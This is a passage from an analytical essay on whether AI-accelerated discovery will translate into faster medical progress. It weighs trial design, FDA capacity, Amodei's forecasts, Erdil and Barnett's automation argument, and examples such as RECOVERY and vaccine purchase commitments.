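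The breeders had DNA and milk records from thousands of earlier bulls and their daughters, so they could check the predictions. No such records exist for a drug that acts on a new target. Doctors can measure something that changes sooner than the disease does, but this can be misleading. Doctors expected some heart drugs to save lives because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often precede a fatal attack. In a trial published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

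AI may find better early measures, and each one could shorten many later trials. But to show that a measure is reliable, researchers first need some trials that run long enough to compare it with patients' eventual outcomes.

### Permission and trust

AI should be able to help regulators read enormous applications, but evidence that it has shortened FDA reviews overall is hard to find. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, but employees told CNN the next month that it sometimes cited studies that did not exist. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that a year later, leadership departures had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. The agency has also proposed a pilot programme on using AI in early trials, but RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and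 academics want clearer goals and measures of success.

Meanwhile, the FDA had more than 1,000 unfilled jobs in November 2026 after a mass departure of staff the year before, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). The same month, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency had quietly shelved a scheme meant to decide on selected drugs within one or two months. AI may therefore have to save a lot of reviewers' time just to make up for the people who left.

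Doctors, patients and buyers also have to agree to use a discovery. AI can change minds to some extent. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI model, and their belief fell by about 20% on average and stayed lower for at least two months. But when Neil Sehgal and colleagues tested chatbots on parents who were hesitant about vaccines, the chatbots raised intention to vaccinate no more than standard public-health material did. Intentions are also easier to change than behaviour. And if every seller has a persuasive chatbot, buyers may reasonably trust all of them less.

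### Amodei's case for loosening limits

The evidence so far comes from AI that helps with parts of the work. In Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, the forecast of 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 concerns something stronger: millions of copies of a model that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as people, and can direct laboratory equipment. Amodei expects even this to run into five limits:

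- The outside world has its own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- More intelligence cannot replace missing data.
- Some systems are too chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people restrict what anyone can do.
- Physical laws are absolute.

Amodei argues that many of these limits loosen with time. AI might find ways to use cells for experiments that now require live animals, build instruments that supply missing data, or help governments improve the trial system. The dairy breeders' DNA test is a modest example of such a change.

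The forecast depends on a small number of discoveries in biology, mostly tools such as CRISPR and gene sequencing. Amodei guesses that about one such discovery a year drives more than half the field's progress, and that more talent could raise the rate at least tenfold. The evidence is that the same few people often make these discoveries, and that others could have made them earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

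This is a good argument for a large rise in discovery, though it relies on successes chosen in hindsight. It also supports faster translation if the new tools make testing easier, but Amodei simply asserts that almost everything else in medicine follows from them. Working on separate tools at the same time avoids some of the delay but requires more laboratories, animals and patients. But if each new treatment depends on lessons from the last, and a round of development takes five years, only two rounds fit into a decade.

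Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. Better drugs need smaller trials, and regulators could approve them sooner. The main example is the COVID-19 vaccines, which Amodei says took nine months and arguably should have taken two. If trials needed less repeating and many ran at once, the forecast could still hold with each drug taking about a year.

The COVID-19 vaccines took only about a year to develop, but conditions were favourable. They built on decades of research, governments paid for much of the work, and infections were common enough to show quickly who was protected. Even so, the trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's highly effective vaccine enrolled about 43,000 people. For a disease that worsens over ten years, even a very effective drug may need a long trial to show that its benefit lasts. Better drugs would help speed up development, but there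 is much less reason to expect every one of them to take only a year.

Amodei also thinks biomedicine is unusually good at getting new treatments into use. That is more plausible for a new pill than for a change like AI-supported mammography.

### Erdil and Barnett on broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that most of AI's benefits will come from research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they estimate how much research contributed to past growth. US output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Privately funded research accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of that, and they add a similar amount for public research, which brings the total to roughly 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from capital deepening, meaning that workers had more or better equipment, and much of the rest came from better management,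 practice and the spread of knowledge.

The 20% probably understates what discoveries contribute, because firms often buy more equipment when a discovery makes it worth buying. If labour accounts for 60% of output, as Erdil and Barnett assume, a standard growth model implies that a 0.4-point gain in efficiency raises growth in output per worker by 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67 points, once firms have invested in response. That would be 35% of the total. Some of the growth from the spread of knowledge also depends on somebody having discovered that knowledge.

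Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to automate a large share of ordinary work before it fully takes over research. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six, such as writing articles and grant applications. The rest involve handling samples, using equipment or managing long projects. An AI system that could do all 14 could probably do most other jobs as well. Since the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, they expect most of the value to come from automating ordinary work.

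If they are right, premise 1 fails once AI can replace researchers entirely, because such AI could also organise trials, sell products and retrain staff. But AI can multiply discoveries without replacing researchers. The agents that found the phage enzymes did the searching, while people did the laboratory work. A large number of discoveries can therefore arrive well before the broad automation that would help move them through the later stages.

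Some critics expect AI research itself to be an early exception. AI researchers are expensive, so companies have a strong reason to automate their work. AI companies already understand the job and own records of how people do it, and few regulations prevent them from automating it. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, because one brilliant idea can make up for many bad ones. These are good reasons to expect discovery to speed up first, which makes premise 1 more plausible during that period.

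Other critics object to measuring value by output. A cure for cancer would be worth far more to patients than it added to GDP, so research could matter more than its share of growth implies. This is a fair objection to the main claim, but patients would still need the cure to pass trials and reach hospitals. Critics also point out that good coding agents are recent, so the lack of a research boom from earlier tools is weak evidence of what people and AI can now do together.

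### When the discoverer is also the user

An organisation that can use its own discovery skips much of the work of translation. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI system that writes and improves programs, found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. The rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and Google had been using it for over a year when DeepMind described the system in May 2025. Google's engineers could test the rule in a simulator and read the code, and they needed no customer, sales force or outside regulator.

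The gain from an in-house discovery still depends on how much of the operation it affects. AlphaEvolve also achieved a 23% speedup in one important calculation used to train Google's Gemini models, but this shortened total training time by only 1%.

For an AI company, such improvements can speed up the next round of research. Erdil and Barnett expect this loop to slow down if experiments need computing power that better ideas cannot replace. They cite an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If that figure applied to AI research and researchers accounted for half the cost, even unlimited free research effort would speed up progress only about fivefold while computing power stayed fixed. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research. If it were 1 or higher, there would be no such limit.

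The rapid growth in Microsoft's patches fits the same pattern, since the company owns the code it fixes. A drug company can't move as quickly because it needs other people to take the risk of a trial and use the drug.

### When both sides use AI

AI can also help people add to a queue as much as it helps others clear it. Suppose a regulator receives 120 applications a year and can decide 100. Its backlog grows each year by 20 applications, or about ten weeks' work. If AI triples both applications and decisions, the backlog grows by 60 a year, which is still about ten weeks' work at the faster pace.

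The wait has not shortened, but the regulator now decides three times as many cases. If the applications are as good as before, it approves three times as many useful products. A queue can therefore persist even when AI has helped. It becomes a problem when the extra applications are worse or the number of approvals is fixed.

In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The agency was worried that AI made it easy to submit so many. Using AI to review applications faster would reduce reviewers' workload, but it would not increase the number of grants funded, because the budget is fixed.

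R Street Institute's *From Queue to Quality* proposes using AI in the FDA's reviews of tobacco products, which have often taken years. The agency could easily test this by randomly assigning some applications to reviewers with AI help and the rest to reviewers without it. It could then compare how long the two groups took and how many errors other reviewers later found. This comparison wouldn't detect whether companies responded by filing many more applications, but the total number of applications would.

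### What people can change without AI

Some limits on turning discoveries into treatments come from rules and budgets that governments could change now. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a 30-year review at a large American cancer centre, which attributed slow enrolment to unrealistic forecasts, overly strict entry criteria and poor coordination between sites. AI might help find eligible patients, but trial organisers could also relax criteria that serve no purpose.

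Britain's RECOVERY trial shows how much a simpler design can speed up a clinical trial. In March 2020 its organisers began testing existing drugs on hospital patients with COVID-19. They asked ordinary hospitals to take part, kept the forms short and compared several treatments at once. The first patient enrolled nine days after the first draft of the plan. Within about 100 days, the trial had enrolled more than 11,000 people and found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators from 41.4% to 29.3%. The National Health Service began recommending the drug almost at once.

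Elsewhere, much of the capacity for testing drugs was wasted. Two FDA officials reviewed 2,895 treatment groups in COVID-19 trials around the world and found that only about 5% were randomised and large enough to give a useful result. RECOVERY had advantages that most trials lack, including a rapid influx of patients, a familiar drug and a result that was clear within 28 days. Its methods would help less with a new drug for a disease that progresses slowly, though shorter forms and shared trial sites would still save time.

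The US health department has a plan to speed up trials, called Operation Trialblazer. *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports doubts that it will be enough.

Governments can also hire more reviewers. A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire staff. According to the US Government Accountability Office, the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Approval times had begun to fall before the law, so the fees probably don't account for the whole drop.

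A promise to buy can help if the limit is a shortage of factories or customers. In 2009 a group of governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of childhood pneumonia. To receive a share, a manufacturer had to agree to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each after an initial subsidy. Companies therefore earned the money for building capacity as well as for having a vaccine.

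Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that three pneumococcal vaccines had been developed and more than 150 million children immunised, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Some of this would have happened anyway, because one vaccine was already on sale in rich countries and others were far along in development. They made a rough comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Use of the pneumococcal vaccine in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than use of the rotavirus vaccine did.

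A prize for the first successful vaccine would have given companies less reason to build factories for poor countries, because the winner could have collected the money without supplying those countries. Prizes make more sense when a product doesn't exist yet and buyers are ready to pay for it. If discoveries were abundant, governments would more often face products that exist but lack buyers ready to pay, and purchase commitments or direct payments for factories would do more to solve that problem.
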